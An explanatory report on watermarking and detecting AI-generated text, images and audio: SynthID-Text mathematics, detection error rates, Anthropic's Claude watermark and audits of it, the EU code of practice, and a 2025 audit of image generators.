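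Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* calls one version the Gumbel Softmax Scheme. It uses the key and the last few tokens to give every candidate token *k* a number *r*ₖ between 0 and 1. The software picks the candidate with the largest value of *r*ₖ^(1/*p*ₖ), where *p*ₖ is the token's original probability. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is chosen with exactly that probability, but the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *r*. The detector therefore adds up −ln(1 − *r*) over the tokens of a text. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, so a total of *S* over *T* tokens gives a z-score of (*S* − *T*)/√*T*.

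An OpenAI engineer built a prototype watermark, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. OpenAI did not release it at the time. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that the company explained in 2024 that it was worried that people could easily remove the mark and that even a low error rate would cause many false accusations at scale.

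Google was the first to use a watermark of this kind in a large product. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described the watermark, SynthID-Text, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. It shares the SynthID name with Google's image watermark but works quite differently. SynthID-Text picks each token by a knockout tournament. The software draws a set of candidates from the model's probabilities, pairs them off, and uses a keyed function *g* to decide which candidate in each pair advances. The function gives each candidate a 0 or a 1 that depends on the key, the candidate and the previous four tokens. Each round has its own function, and the last candidate left becomes the next token.

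With *m* rounds and *T* tokens, the detector's basic score is the average of all the values that the chosen tokens received:

Score = (1/*mT*) Σₜ Σₗ *g*ₗ(*x*ₜ, *r*ₜ).

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *r*ₜ is the seed computed from the key and the four tokens before it, and ℓ indexes the rounds. Unmarked text should average 0.5.

### One round, worked through

When the model has to choose between "closed" and "shut" in a single-round tournament, the software draws two candidates independently. The chance that both are the same word is Σ*p*², the sum of the squared probabilities. If the two words are equally likely, this is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

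If the two candidates are the same, the key has nothing to decide. The winner's value is 0 or 1 with equal chance and averages 0.5. If they differ, the winner has the higher of two independent values. That is 1 unless both are 0, so it averages 0.75. Putting the cases together:

mean score = 0.5 × Σ*p*² + 0.75 × (1 − Σ*p*²) = 0.5 + 0.25(1 − Σ*p*²).

For "closed" and "shut", the expected score is 0.625. The score of an unmarked token has a standard deviation of 0.5, so over *T* tokens the expected statistic is *z* = 2√*T* × (mean score − 0.5). If every token in a passage were an even choice between two words, 200 tokens would give a *z* of about 3.5, which roughly one unmarked passage in 5,000 would reach by chance. A passage of 1,000 tokens would give about 7.9.

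Few passages offer that much choice. The table shows what happens to the expected *z* when one word becomes more likely than the other.

| Typical choice between two words | Σ*p*² | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 17.7 |
| 82% and 18% | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

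If each token is a choice between two options with probabilities of 95% and 5%, a watermarked passage of 200 tokens has an expected *z* of only 0.7, and about a quarter of unmarked passages would score at least that high. It would take 5,000 such tokens to provide as much evidence as 200 tokens chosen at even odds.

The watermark preserves the model's probabilities on average across many contexts. In the example, after one run of four tokens, the key may give "closed" a 1 and "shut" a 0, so "closed" is chosen three times in four. After a different run, the values may be reversed. Over many contexts these biases cancel out, and each word keeps its 50% probability. But repeated answers to the same prompt with the same key are subject to the same biases, so they resemble one another more than they otherwise would. For a similar reason, the software leaves a token unmarked if the run of four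 tokens before it has already occurred in the response. Otherwise the key would bias the text the same way each time, which could cause it to repeat in a loop.

Real systems use many rounds, and Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30. Each round adds another keyed value per token to the evidence, but the gain shrinks from round to round because each one leaves less randomness in the choice of token. A literal 30-round tournament would start with more than a billion candidates for each token, so Google devised a faster way to do the calculation. On one of its models, the watermark increased the time per token by 0.57%.

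In SynthID-Text, Google can also let more than two candidates compete in each match. This makes the watermark stronger but distorts the model's probabilities, as a green list does. Gemini, Google's assistant, uses two candidates per match.

### Where there is too little choice

All these methods depend on entropy, the amount of choice the model has at each token. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right next word is "Mathematica", so both candidates in the tournament will almost certainly be that word. Factual writing has many such places. In proofreading, the model mostly copies what the user wrote, so only the corrections can carry a watermark. Computer code has to follow a strict syntax and reuse names the programmer has already chosen, which leaves mainly the comments and a few arbitrary names for the watermark.

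Nemecek and colleagues measured the effect with the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts. It found 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens, and between 56% and 59% at 400. On code it was hardly better than guessing, scoring a random marked sample above a random unmarked one only 55% to 57% of the time. Between a quarter and a third of the code samples were identical with the watermark on and off.

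A single round would detect the even-choice passage in the table about 89% of the time at 200 tokens and the same error rate. That is much higher than the rate in the experiment, so the experiment's prose evidently offered much less choice. The researchers used the simplest detector, and the trained one that Google also distributes may detect more. Still, their result is far below the 98% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported for passages of the same length, using a small, old model and a method that distorts the text to make the mark stronger. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger models, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. Watermarks in text may therefore get weaker as models improve.

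Under the EU's code of practice on marking, signatories have to watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Below that length, even a passage where the model had many word choices gives weak evidence of a watermark, and no detector could confidently identify marked headlines or one-line replies. Detection is still poor just above the threshold, as the 39% shows. PLMJ, another law firm, notes that the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as one of the less reliable mechanisms.

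A minimum length does not solve the problem of predictable text, since a 2,000-token program is well over the threshold but may carry almost no signal. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the AI Act's duty to make output detectable applies to code as much as prose, and that nobody outside the companies can tell whether they comply. Developers have good reason to switch the watermark off when the next token is nearly certain, but none has disclosed whether it does so or for how much of its output.

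### Whether the watermark changes the writing

Google tested the watermark on its own users before adopting it. The company sent a random share of requests to a watermarked version of Gemini and an equal number to the ordinary version, then compared how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down across about 20 million responses. Watermarked responses had a thumbs-up rate 0.01% higher and a thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

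Dathathri and colleagues also had people compare marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. The answers came from Gemma 7B, one of Google's openly available models. The raters showed no significant preference in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Google published the data from this smaller test.

404 Media, a technology news site, objected that the judges in the Gemini test were people who ask an AI to write for them, not people who care about writing. This is a fair criticism of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are crude and would probably miss a slight loss of style. The side-by-side ratings are better evidence, though they come from a much smaller model. The mathematics is a stronger argument than either, because with two candidates per match, a single response is, averaged over the keys, exactly as likely as it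 would have been without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues make the same observation to play down Google's live test, whose result they consider almost inevitable.

Their own experiment supports Google's claim about prose. For each of 500 prompts, they generated a watermarked answer, an unmarked answer from the same random seed, and a second unmarked answer from a different seed. The watermarked text differed from the unmarked text no more than the two unmarked answers differed from each other. The results on code were mixed. Gemma's programs passed their tests slightly more often with the watermark (61.8% against 61.4%), while Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, a small drop that is hard to attribute to chance.

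The writer John Gruber argued in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) that a tool should not give up "an iota" of clarity or meaning to embed hidden clues about where a text came from. This is a strong objection to a green list, which makes the model use words it would otherwise have avoided. It is weaker against a method like SynthID-Text, because the model would have used a random number to choose between "closed" and "shut" even without the watermark. Neither this nor any test of quality would reassure a reader who thinks that no word should be there for a hidden purpose.

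### Anthropic's watermark

Gruber was responding to an August 2026 announcement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company said that Claude models released from 2 August onward would watermark all the text they generate, and that users could not turn this off. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text and places it in the family that began with Aaronson's proposal. According to Anthropic, the key changes only the source of the randomness, and the watermark never makes Claude use a word that it would not have considered anyway. Some press reports instead described the method as a secret list of favoured words.

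The watermark applies worldwide, although the EU's AI Act is the reason for it. Anthropic said it did not yet have a durable way to limit marking by region. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, wondered why, since the software adds the mark as it generates each response and could in principle do so only for European users. Raschka quoted a reader's answer that a provider cannot know where a text will end up, but still found the rule very strict and compared it to banning a drug in the United States because somebody might export it to Europe.

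Anthropic has since extended the watermark to older models, and the table in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now includes models as old as Claude Opus 3. Anthropic warns that output from six of the older models may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes the temperature or either of two related settings, top_p and top_k, which prevent the model from choosing unlikely tokens. Software firms that use Claude through its API can adjust these settings, so a firm that does so with Claude Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5, for example, may get unmarked text without trying to evade the watermark.

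Anthropic also says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation. This is consistent with the published design of SynthID-Text, which carries no message. But the company could have chosen a design that does identify users. Researchers have built text watermarks that carry an account number, and a developer could more simply give each customer a separate key and check which key matches the text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test can tell a shared key from separate ones, so users cannot confirm or refute Anthropic's statement.

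Outsiders have had some success testing whether a watermark is present. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked Claude models thousands of times to write a long number and then pick one of four fruits. A keyed watermark will make the choice of fruit depend on the number's last digit, which it otherwise should not, because that digit is among the tokens that determine which fruit the key makes more likely. This effect should be the same whatever sentence the number appears in.

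In September, before Anthropic listed Claude Sonnet 5 as watermarked, the model's choice of fruit hardly varied with the digit. The share of the most popular fruit differed by at most 12 percentage points between digits. In November, after Anthropic had listed it, the same prompts produced a spread of 47 points. The digits that made each fruit more likely were also largely the same as for Claude Fable 5.1, which had been watermarked since its release, as expected if the two models share keys.

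The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence in the audit. The verdict on Fable was formally inconclusive because the model had refused many requests, and refused some digits more often than others. The size of the effect is also not enough to show that a model is watermarked, since an unmarked model from another developer showed an equally large effect under the same test. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no effect even after Anthropic listed it as marked. Desyatirikov used the default settings, so Anthropic's warning about that model does not explain the result. The result does not prove that the mark is missing, because this kind of test can miss a working watermark. An earlier version of the test found nothing on Fable, and an experiment on an open model showed one possible reason. If the watermarking software counts the user's prompt as text that has already occurred, it leaves the token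 after any copied phrase unmarked, and the test examined those tokens. It is not known whether Claude's software works this way.

### Editing, paraphrase and translation

Small edits weaken a text watermark without removing it. In SynthID-Text, each token's value depends on the four tokens before it, so replacing one token spoils the evidence at that position and the next four. Replacing every tenth token therefore removes half of the evidence. In the even-choice example, this would reduce *z* from 7.9 to about 4 for a 1,000-token text, which is still convincing, and from 3.5 to about 1.8 for a 200-token text, which the detector would probably miss.

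A green list that depends on only one previous token withstands editing better. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that an attacker who knew the lists and changed 200 tokens of an all-green, 1,000-token text in the most damaging way would still leave a *z* of about 6.3. But with such a short context, common word pairs always get the same treatment. A human text that repeats a pair that happens to count as green many times could set off the detector, unless the detector counts each pair only once.

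Rewriting is far more effective at removing a watermark. When a second model paraphrases a marked text, it chooses nearly all the words again without the key, so the signal drops substantially. The watermark does not survive translation. Aaronson conceded in 2022 that a paraphrase by another AI would defeat the scheme. Anthropic says the same of a complete rewrite, though it suggests that one may then question whether the text is still AI-generated. That argument is less convincing when another model does the rewriting in a few seconds and keeps the ideas and structure.

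Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, take it as established that no strong watermark can withstand an attacker who keeps adapting the text. This theoretical result assumes that the attacker can rewrite the text and judge whether each rewrite is as good as the original. Most people with access to a second language model can do both. A locally run model is enough, and it need not add a watermark of its own.

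Removal tools do not necessarily work. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, more than ten thousand users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked a program that was supposed to strip Claude's watermark, though its makers had published no evidence that it did. At the same time, some critics were complaining that the watermark was impossible to remove. Nemecek and colleagues observe that the two claims cannot both be true, and that published research contradicts each of them. In the flooded bridge example, a careless user who pastes a long news item from a chatbot will probably leave a detectable watermark, while a propagandist who expects to be checked can easily avoid leaving one.

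### Human writing that carries a mark

Many people ask a model to tidy text they wrote themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that uses Claude only to clean up, translate or format a press release drafted by a person. The finished document could still carry an AI signature.

Anthropic replied that the watermark applies only to the words Claude chooses. In a proofread text, nearly all the words are still the author's, and the corrections may be too few to detect. In the one-round example, suppose the press release is 500 tokens long and Claude changes 20 of them, each an even choice between two words. The expected *z* is about 0.2, which no detector could distinguish from chance. If Claude rewrites half of the tokens, *z* rises to about 2.8, and a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts would probably flag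 the release.

So the complaint is largely wrong about proofreading but right about heavier editing. Anthropic accepts the second point and says that a mark shows only that Claude was probably involved, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. Nobody has published how often a deployed detector flags human writing that a model has edited.

Translation is the hardest case for the author. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the result carries the watermark at full strength even if a person wrote the original without help. People who write in a second language are more likely to use translation this way. Another reason OpenAI gave for holding back its own watermark in 2024 was that detection would burden non-native speakers more.

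## Detecting a mark and interpreting the result

A watermark detector scores a file or passage for one particular pattern and compares the score with a threshold. Google's published text detector has two thresholds, so it can give three answers: watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the tools companies offer the public show only the answer, so a user cannot tell a text that barely crossed the threshold from one far above it.

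Some tools also show where the mark is. When a user uploads a video to Gemini, the assistant scans the sound and the pictures separately. Google gives the sample answer "SynthID detected within the audio between 10-20 secs", with no mark found in the visuals. That result could come from a real recording with a synthetic voice added, or from a video whose pictures were made by another company's model. Gemini uses its own reasoning to word the reply, so the user has to separate the scan result from the assistant's commentary.

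### Why a detector finds only its own marks

A text detector needs the secret key that guided the choice of words. With the wrong key, a marked text scores no better than chance. Google and Anthropic both use SynthID-Text, but with different keys, so neither company's detector can find the other's watermark. An image decoder likewise recognises only the pattern added by the network it was trained with.

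Companies can agree to share a detector. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, the chip maker NVIDIA and the Korean internet company Kakao as partners whose marks Google's detector can read, with Apple to follow. Signed metadata needs no such agreement, because any software that supports Content Credentials can read a record from OpenAI or Anthropic, although each company's checker looks only for that company's records.

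### Detectors that need no mark

Forensic detectors look for signs of AI in the content itself, such as the style of a text or small flaws in a picture. Text detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. They work without the model developer's cooperation, so they can examine text from a model that adds no watermark. Their accuracy depends on how different the two kinds of writing are, and a user can reduce the difference by paraphrasing the text or asking the model for another style.

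In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe such detectors as extremely successful in many domains but without a guaranteed false positive rate (the share of human-written texts that a detector flags). The detectors' makers measure this rate on a test set, which reveals little about writing unlike that set. They report that Pangram 4 flags some peer reviews that a person wrote and an AI polished, and that GPTZero produces the most false positives on short documents. Older tools were much more likely to wrongly flag essays by people writing in English as a second language than essays by native speakers. OpenAI withdrew a classifier of this kind in 2023 because of its low accuracy.

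The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* allows providers to add a forensic detector to find content whose marks somebody has removed. The drafters judged these tools not "mature enough" to meet the AI Act's quality requirements, and let providers restrict the results to verified experts. This caution seems right when the results could be used to accuse individuals. A known error rate is less of a problem for a researcher estimating how much of a large collection is AI-generated, because the researcher can correct the total for it.

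### How often a flag is wrong

Even with a low false positive rate, most flags can be wrong if few of the texts carry a mark. Suppose somebody runs a detector on 10,000 texts, and it catches 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones.

| Texts that carry the mark | Marked texts flagged | Unmarked texts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Share of unflagged texts that are marked |
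|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 1.2% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 10.1% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 55.3% | 0.2% |

If π is the share of texts that are marked, *d* the share of marked texts that the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate, then

share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − π) / (*f*(1 − π) + *d*π).

The detector is the same in every row. When one text in ten is marked, about one flag in ten is wrong, and when one in a hundred is marked, more than half of the flags are wrong. The same calculation applies when a teacher checks a single essay, with π as the probability the teacher would have given to AI use before running the test. If the student has no history of AI use, a flag may be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

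A detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% are realistic. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes company tests in which OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, performed about this well on 200-token passages about psychology. At 400 tokens, detection rises to about 95%, but if one text in ten is marked, the share of flags that are wrong falls only from 10.1% to 8.7%. Keeping detection at 80% but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce that share to 1.1%.

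Editing marked texts means the detector catches fewer of them, so a larger share of its flags are wrong. If it caught only 17% of marked texts, the figure in Rijo's headline, it would flag 170 out of 1,000 and still flag 90 unmarked texts, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

### When the real error rate is not 1%

OpenAI's 1% is a target, and a detector can miss it by a wide margin. Dao and colleagues tested seven text watermarks with 1,000 keys each, usually on 10,000 unmarked passages from each of a dozen collections, and found two causes of such misses.

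Many watermarks guarantee a false positive rate only as an average over all possible keys, but a company chooses one key and uses it on everything. If nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a company that draws the tenth key will wrongly flag ten times as much human writing as advertised. With the green-list method and Aaronson's, around 10% of keys wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of passages in a collection of web pages, and a similar share did so on computer code. Bad keys typically happen to favor phrases that people often write. TextGrain did better because it takes four previous tokens into account. On the collection where it did worst, 4.5% of its keys wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of passages, and a few exceeded twice the target rate.

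The other cause affects detectors that have no formula for their threshold. Engineers run such a detector on a sample of unmarked text and set the threshold so that it flags 1% of the sample. Dao and colleagues did this for SynthID-Text's trained detector, using web pages. The threshold worked on other pages from the same collection, but on Python code it failed for all 1,000 keys, and with the average key the detector flagged more than a third of the unmarked programs. At that rate, if one program in ten were marked and the detector caught 80% of those, roughly four flags in five would be wrong.

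Google and Anthropic may avoid this, perhaps by calibrating on code as well. The researchers could not check because those detectors are not public, and they had to rebuild textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report. The experiment shows that calibration easily fails when the text changes, and no company can calibrate on every kind of text that people will submit.

The first problem has a simple remedy. If the false positive rate averages *t* over all keys, the share of keys with a rate above *a* can be at most *t*/*a*, because otherwise those keys alone would push the average above *t*. To ensure that no more than 0.5% of keys exceed a rate of 0.5%, a company can therefore set *t* to 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%. At this threshold, none of the tested keys exceeded 1.5%. On texts of 1,000 tokens, detection stayed at 99.9% for textGrain and fell from 98.6% to 95.3% for Aaronson's method.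 Detection falls more on short passages, which are already the hardest to detect. The remedy does not work for SynthID-Text's trained detector, which does not guarantee an average false positive rate.

### What the EU code requires of detectors

The European Commission announced the final code on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Providers that sign it must supply a detector for every kind of mark they use. They can do this by publishing a specification that others can use to build one, distributing software, or running an online service. The general public must be able to check any content it might see.

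Detection must be free. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users and substantial running costs may charge people who send an unusually high number of requests, but regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups must always get unlimited free access.

The code makes an exception for free-form text. Text watermarks are less reliable and may give misleading results, so providers may restrict the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need until better methods become standard.

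Providers must delete submitted content immediately after the check and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. This matters to a journalist checking a leaked recording, for example. Users must also be able to download a signed result containing a hash of the content, the time and an identifier for the detector. A student could use this file to prove what the detector returned for an essay, though not that the detector was right. Each result must show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or forensic analysis.

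If a provider retires a detector, the replacement must still find the old marks. A company that closes down without a replacement has to hand its detector to the authorities.

The code also sets four quality requirements, which a provider's marks and detectors have to meet together:

- Effectiveness: people can access the results and understand them. The code sets no numerical measure for this.
- Reliability: providers measure error rates on content of varied length, size and subject, including content without their mark.
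- Robustness: detection withstands ordinary changes, from compression and cropping to printing and scanning, and providers assess it against deliberate removal and copying of marks.
- Interoperability: people can detect content from different systems, whatever marking technique each one uses.

The second requirement sets no maximum error rate, so a provider could report a poor result and still argue that it had done what was technically feasible. The third covers paraphrasing and translation into another language and back, which text watermarks generally do not survive. The code's demands for text therefore depend mostly on the phrase "to the extent technically feasible". The duty to test varied content is more useful because it could expose the kind of failure that Dao and colleagues found on computer code.

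### Finding the right detector

Someone who sees the picture of the flooded bridge on a social network does not know whose model made it, and so does not know which detector to try. By 2 February 2027, signatories must implement at least one of four solutions:

1. A standard access method, through which software can send a query to the relevant detectors and interpret their answers.
2. A "signpost", a publicly readable signal in the content that shows which detector to use.
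3. A shared detector, run by a group of providers that any other signatory can join.
4. Another solution that achieves comparable interoperability.

Checking one text with many detectors raises the risk of a false alarm. If 50 developers each ran a text detector with a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, an unmarked text would have about a 40% chance of setting off at least one. A signpost avoids this by identifying which detector to use, and under the code, providers that use the first route are to read a signpost where one exists. But anyone who wants to hide a picture's origin has a reason to remove the signpost, and the watermark may then survive without anyone knowing which detector to use. A shared detector would avoid this problem, and its operators could set one threshold for the combined error rate. Google's detector for itself and its partners is close to this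 model, but it would have to be open to every signatory to satisfy the third route.

### The tools of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

All three companies let anyone check some kinds of file, and none lets the general public check text for its watermark.

Google's detector was available to selected testers for more than a year before its public release, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). The early version, described in Google's *SynthID Detector*, accepted text as well as media. The public version, announced on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), covers images, video and audio.

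Anthropic's file checker runs in the user's browser, so the file never leaves the device. According to *Check if a file was made with Claude*, the checker reads only the credential attached to the file. For text, Anthropic offers a private preview to the kinds of organisation named in the EU code and to selected businesses that must check their own Claude output.

OpenAI began taking applications for its text detector on 5 October and decides them case by case. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

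| Tool | Who may use it | What it looks for | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verifier | Anyone | OpenAI's watermarks and Content Credentials in images, and its watermarks in audio | OpenAI's tools may have made the file before marking began, or the signals may be lost |
| OpenAI's text detector | Approved researchers and expert organisations | OpenAI's text watermark | The text may be short, reworded or from a product that adds no mark |
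| Google's SynthID Detector | Anyone | Watermarks from Google and its partners in images, video and audio | The file may come from another company's system, or its watermark may be damaged |
| Anthropic's file checker | Anyone | Claude's Content Credentials | Someone may have converted, re-saved or taken a screenshot of the file |
| Anthropic's text preview | Eligible organisations and selected businesses | Claude's text watermark | The text may be short, heavily edited, translated or from an unmarked model |

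In every row, a negative result does not rule out that AI made the content. If the photo app used OpenAI's image model, OpenAI's verifier and Google's detector could both find the watermark in a screenshot of the bridge, while Anthropic's checker would find nothing. A viewer who tried only Anthropic's tool might conclude that the photograph was real, a mistake Anthropic warns against in a separate support article.

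OpenAI cautions that a positive result does not show who made a picture, or that it is accurate, unedited or in its proper context. A SynthID watermark can mean that AI generated a file or only edited it, and Google's description of the detector covers both cases. Simons's claim that the watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file is therefore too strong.

### Who should be able to check

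The best argument for making detectors public is that the people who come across the content are the ones who need the answer. A restricted detector also leaves them dependent on the company that runs it. Nemecek and colleagues observe that if a detector wrongly attributes a person's writing to a model, that person can contest the finding only through the developer's own tools. They want developers to give outsiders a detector that reports its score, disclose how they calibrated it, and provide an independent way to dispute results. With such access, researchers could measure how often a deployed detector flags human writing that a model has edited.

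Gowal and colleagues warned that a publicly available detector lets an attacker keep altering a picture until the watermark disappears. A forger can also alter a genuine photograph, keeping each change that brings it closer to a positive result. A numerical score makes both attacks easier, because it shows whether each small change helped. The EU code therefore requires protection for detectors where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks, and encourages limits on the number of requests.

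This argument is much stronger for images than for text. Removing an image watermark without visible damage takes some precision, so feedback from a detector is useful. A person can remove a text watermark by having another model paraphrase the passage, without consulting a detector. Restricting text detectors therefore does little to prevent removal, though it does make forgery harder. According to Rijo, OpenAI cited the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, which is a better reason for the restriction. An employer or teacher with an easy public tool would probably use it on short texts and treat every flag as proof.

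Researchers have designed cryptographic watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but only the developer can create, which prevents forgery even when the detector is public. They do not prevent removal, because an attacker can run the check privately as often as needed. For deployed image watermarks, a reasonable compromise is a public tool that limits requests and answers only yes or no, with scores reserved for accredited testers. For text watermarks, these testers need access before the public does, because outsiders have not yet measured the error rates of the detectors that companies use.

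## How much AI output is marked in practice

A detector can find only marks that somebody has added. In 2025, before the European and Californian rules applied, an outside audit found machine-readable marks in the output of 19 of 50 image generators. The largest developers have since announced much more marking, but outsiders have checked little of it.

### When the duties began

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems that came onto the market from that day. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to comply.

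The extra four months applied only to these marks. Deployers had to begin labelling deepfakes on 2 August, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. If a local news site published the picture of the flooded bridge in September as if it were real, the site had to add a visible label, even though the photo app could still lawfully export the file without a mark if the app was already on the market in July.

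AI-written text needs a visible label only if somebody publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, no label is needed if a person has reviewed its substance, not just its grammar, and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Much of the AI-written text that Europeans read may therefore need a hidden mark but no visible label.

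A provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). If the photo app's maker has a turnover of €2 million, the most it could pay is €60,000.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the European duty. It applies to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

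China acted earlier, issuing labelling measures in March 2025 that took effect on 1 September. According to a late 2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, the accompanying national standard covers text, images, audio, video and virtual environments. It specifies details such as the size of a label, the speed of a spoken notice and how long a notice stays on screen.

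### Fifty image generators before the rules

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) of Maastricht University audited 50 widely used image generators. They took the top results from Google and from Apple's App Store, and added popular image models from Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models. They included a developer's own product only if people in Europe could try it free.

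The researchers made at least two pictures with each system. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the second, they asked instead for a photograph of the river Maas flooding Maastricht.

They then inspected the metadata of each file and ran three detectors: C2PA's checking tool, Google's watermark detector, and a detector for an open-source watermark that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use. They also read each provider's documentation and any public code. A system counted as marked if they found a mark in its files or its documentation described one.

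| Kind of system | Systems | With a machine-readable mark | With a visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product, such as ChatGPT or Midjourney | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Product built on another company's API | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model running on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App under its own brand that does not name its model | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

The 38% figure overstates how much is marked, because five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark. Gemini was the only one that used both, but its metadata did not follow the Content Credentials standard. None of the 50 systems was found to combine Content Credentials with an invisible watermark, a combination the EU code now requires for images.

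All nine systems with visible labels put them on every picture, not only on deepfakes. In five of the nine, users could remove the label by changing a setting or paying for a subscription. The 8% figure for deepfake labelling in the paper's abstract probably refers to the other four. The figure is 18% in the abstract of the published version, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig's *Missing the Mark* (2026).

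### Why the smaller providers lagged

Developers marked pictures from their own products far more often than their business customers marked theirs. Stability AI, for example, watermarked pictures from its DreamStudio website, but the audit found no mark in pictures from three versions of its Stable Diffusion model on Hugging Face. Pictures from many apps built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs also lacked the watermark those developers use.

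This is a problem for the AI Act, because its marking duty falls on firms like the maker of the photo app rather than the developer of the image model. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that the developer is better placed to add the mark. Only a few companies develop advanced image models, so they are easier to supervise, and they can write the requirement into their licences. A small firm working alone will probably choose the cheapest method, metadata, or do nothing.

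The researchers suggest that self-interest explains much of the pattern. Companies such as Google and X run platforms that unmarked AI pictures could degrade, and developers also want to keep those pictures out of their training data. App makers have less to gain, and several used a visible label mainly to get customers to pay for its removal. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since Midjourney and Ideogram also marked their pictures and neither owns a major social network.

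The audit may have missed some marks. A provider could use a private watermark without disclosing it. Some systems also had no download button, so the researchers had to save the pictures in ways that may have removed metadata.

The 38% figure is a share of systems, not of pictures, so ChatGPT counts the same as an obscure phone app. This is a more important limitation for judging how much output carries a mark. Suppose the ten developers' own products made 90% of all pictures, and that marked and unmarked systems made the same number of pictures on average, both among those products and among the other systems. About 75% of pictures would then come from a system that adds marks. If those ten products made only half of the pictures, the figure would be about 54%.

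### Who signed the EU code

By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling, according to the European Commission. By 18 November, 266 had signed. Of the 266, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

The number of AI developers among the signatories is much smaller than these totals. Companies that sell marking or detection tools can also sign the providers' section, and its signatories include the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council. Advertising agencies, Greek news sites and the National Bank of Romania have signed the deployers' section.

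Most of the best-known language model developers have signed as providers, including Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The November list does not include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Alibaba, ByteDance or DeepSeek. Several image specialists are also missing, including Adobe, Midjourney, Runway and Stability AI.

Whether a company has signed is a poor guide to its practice. Of the eight developers that the audit found marking pictures from their own products in 2025, only OpenAI and Google have signed. Adobe has not, although its Firefly was the only one of the 50 audited systems with both a consistent machine-readable mark and a visible label that users could not switch off.

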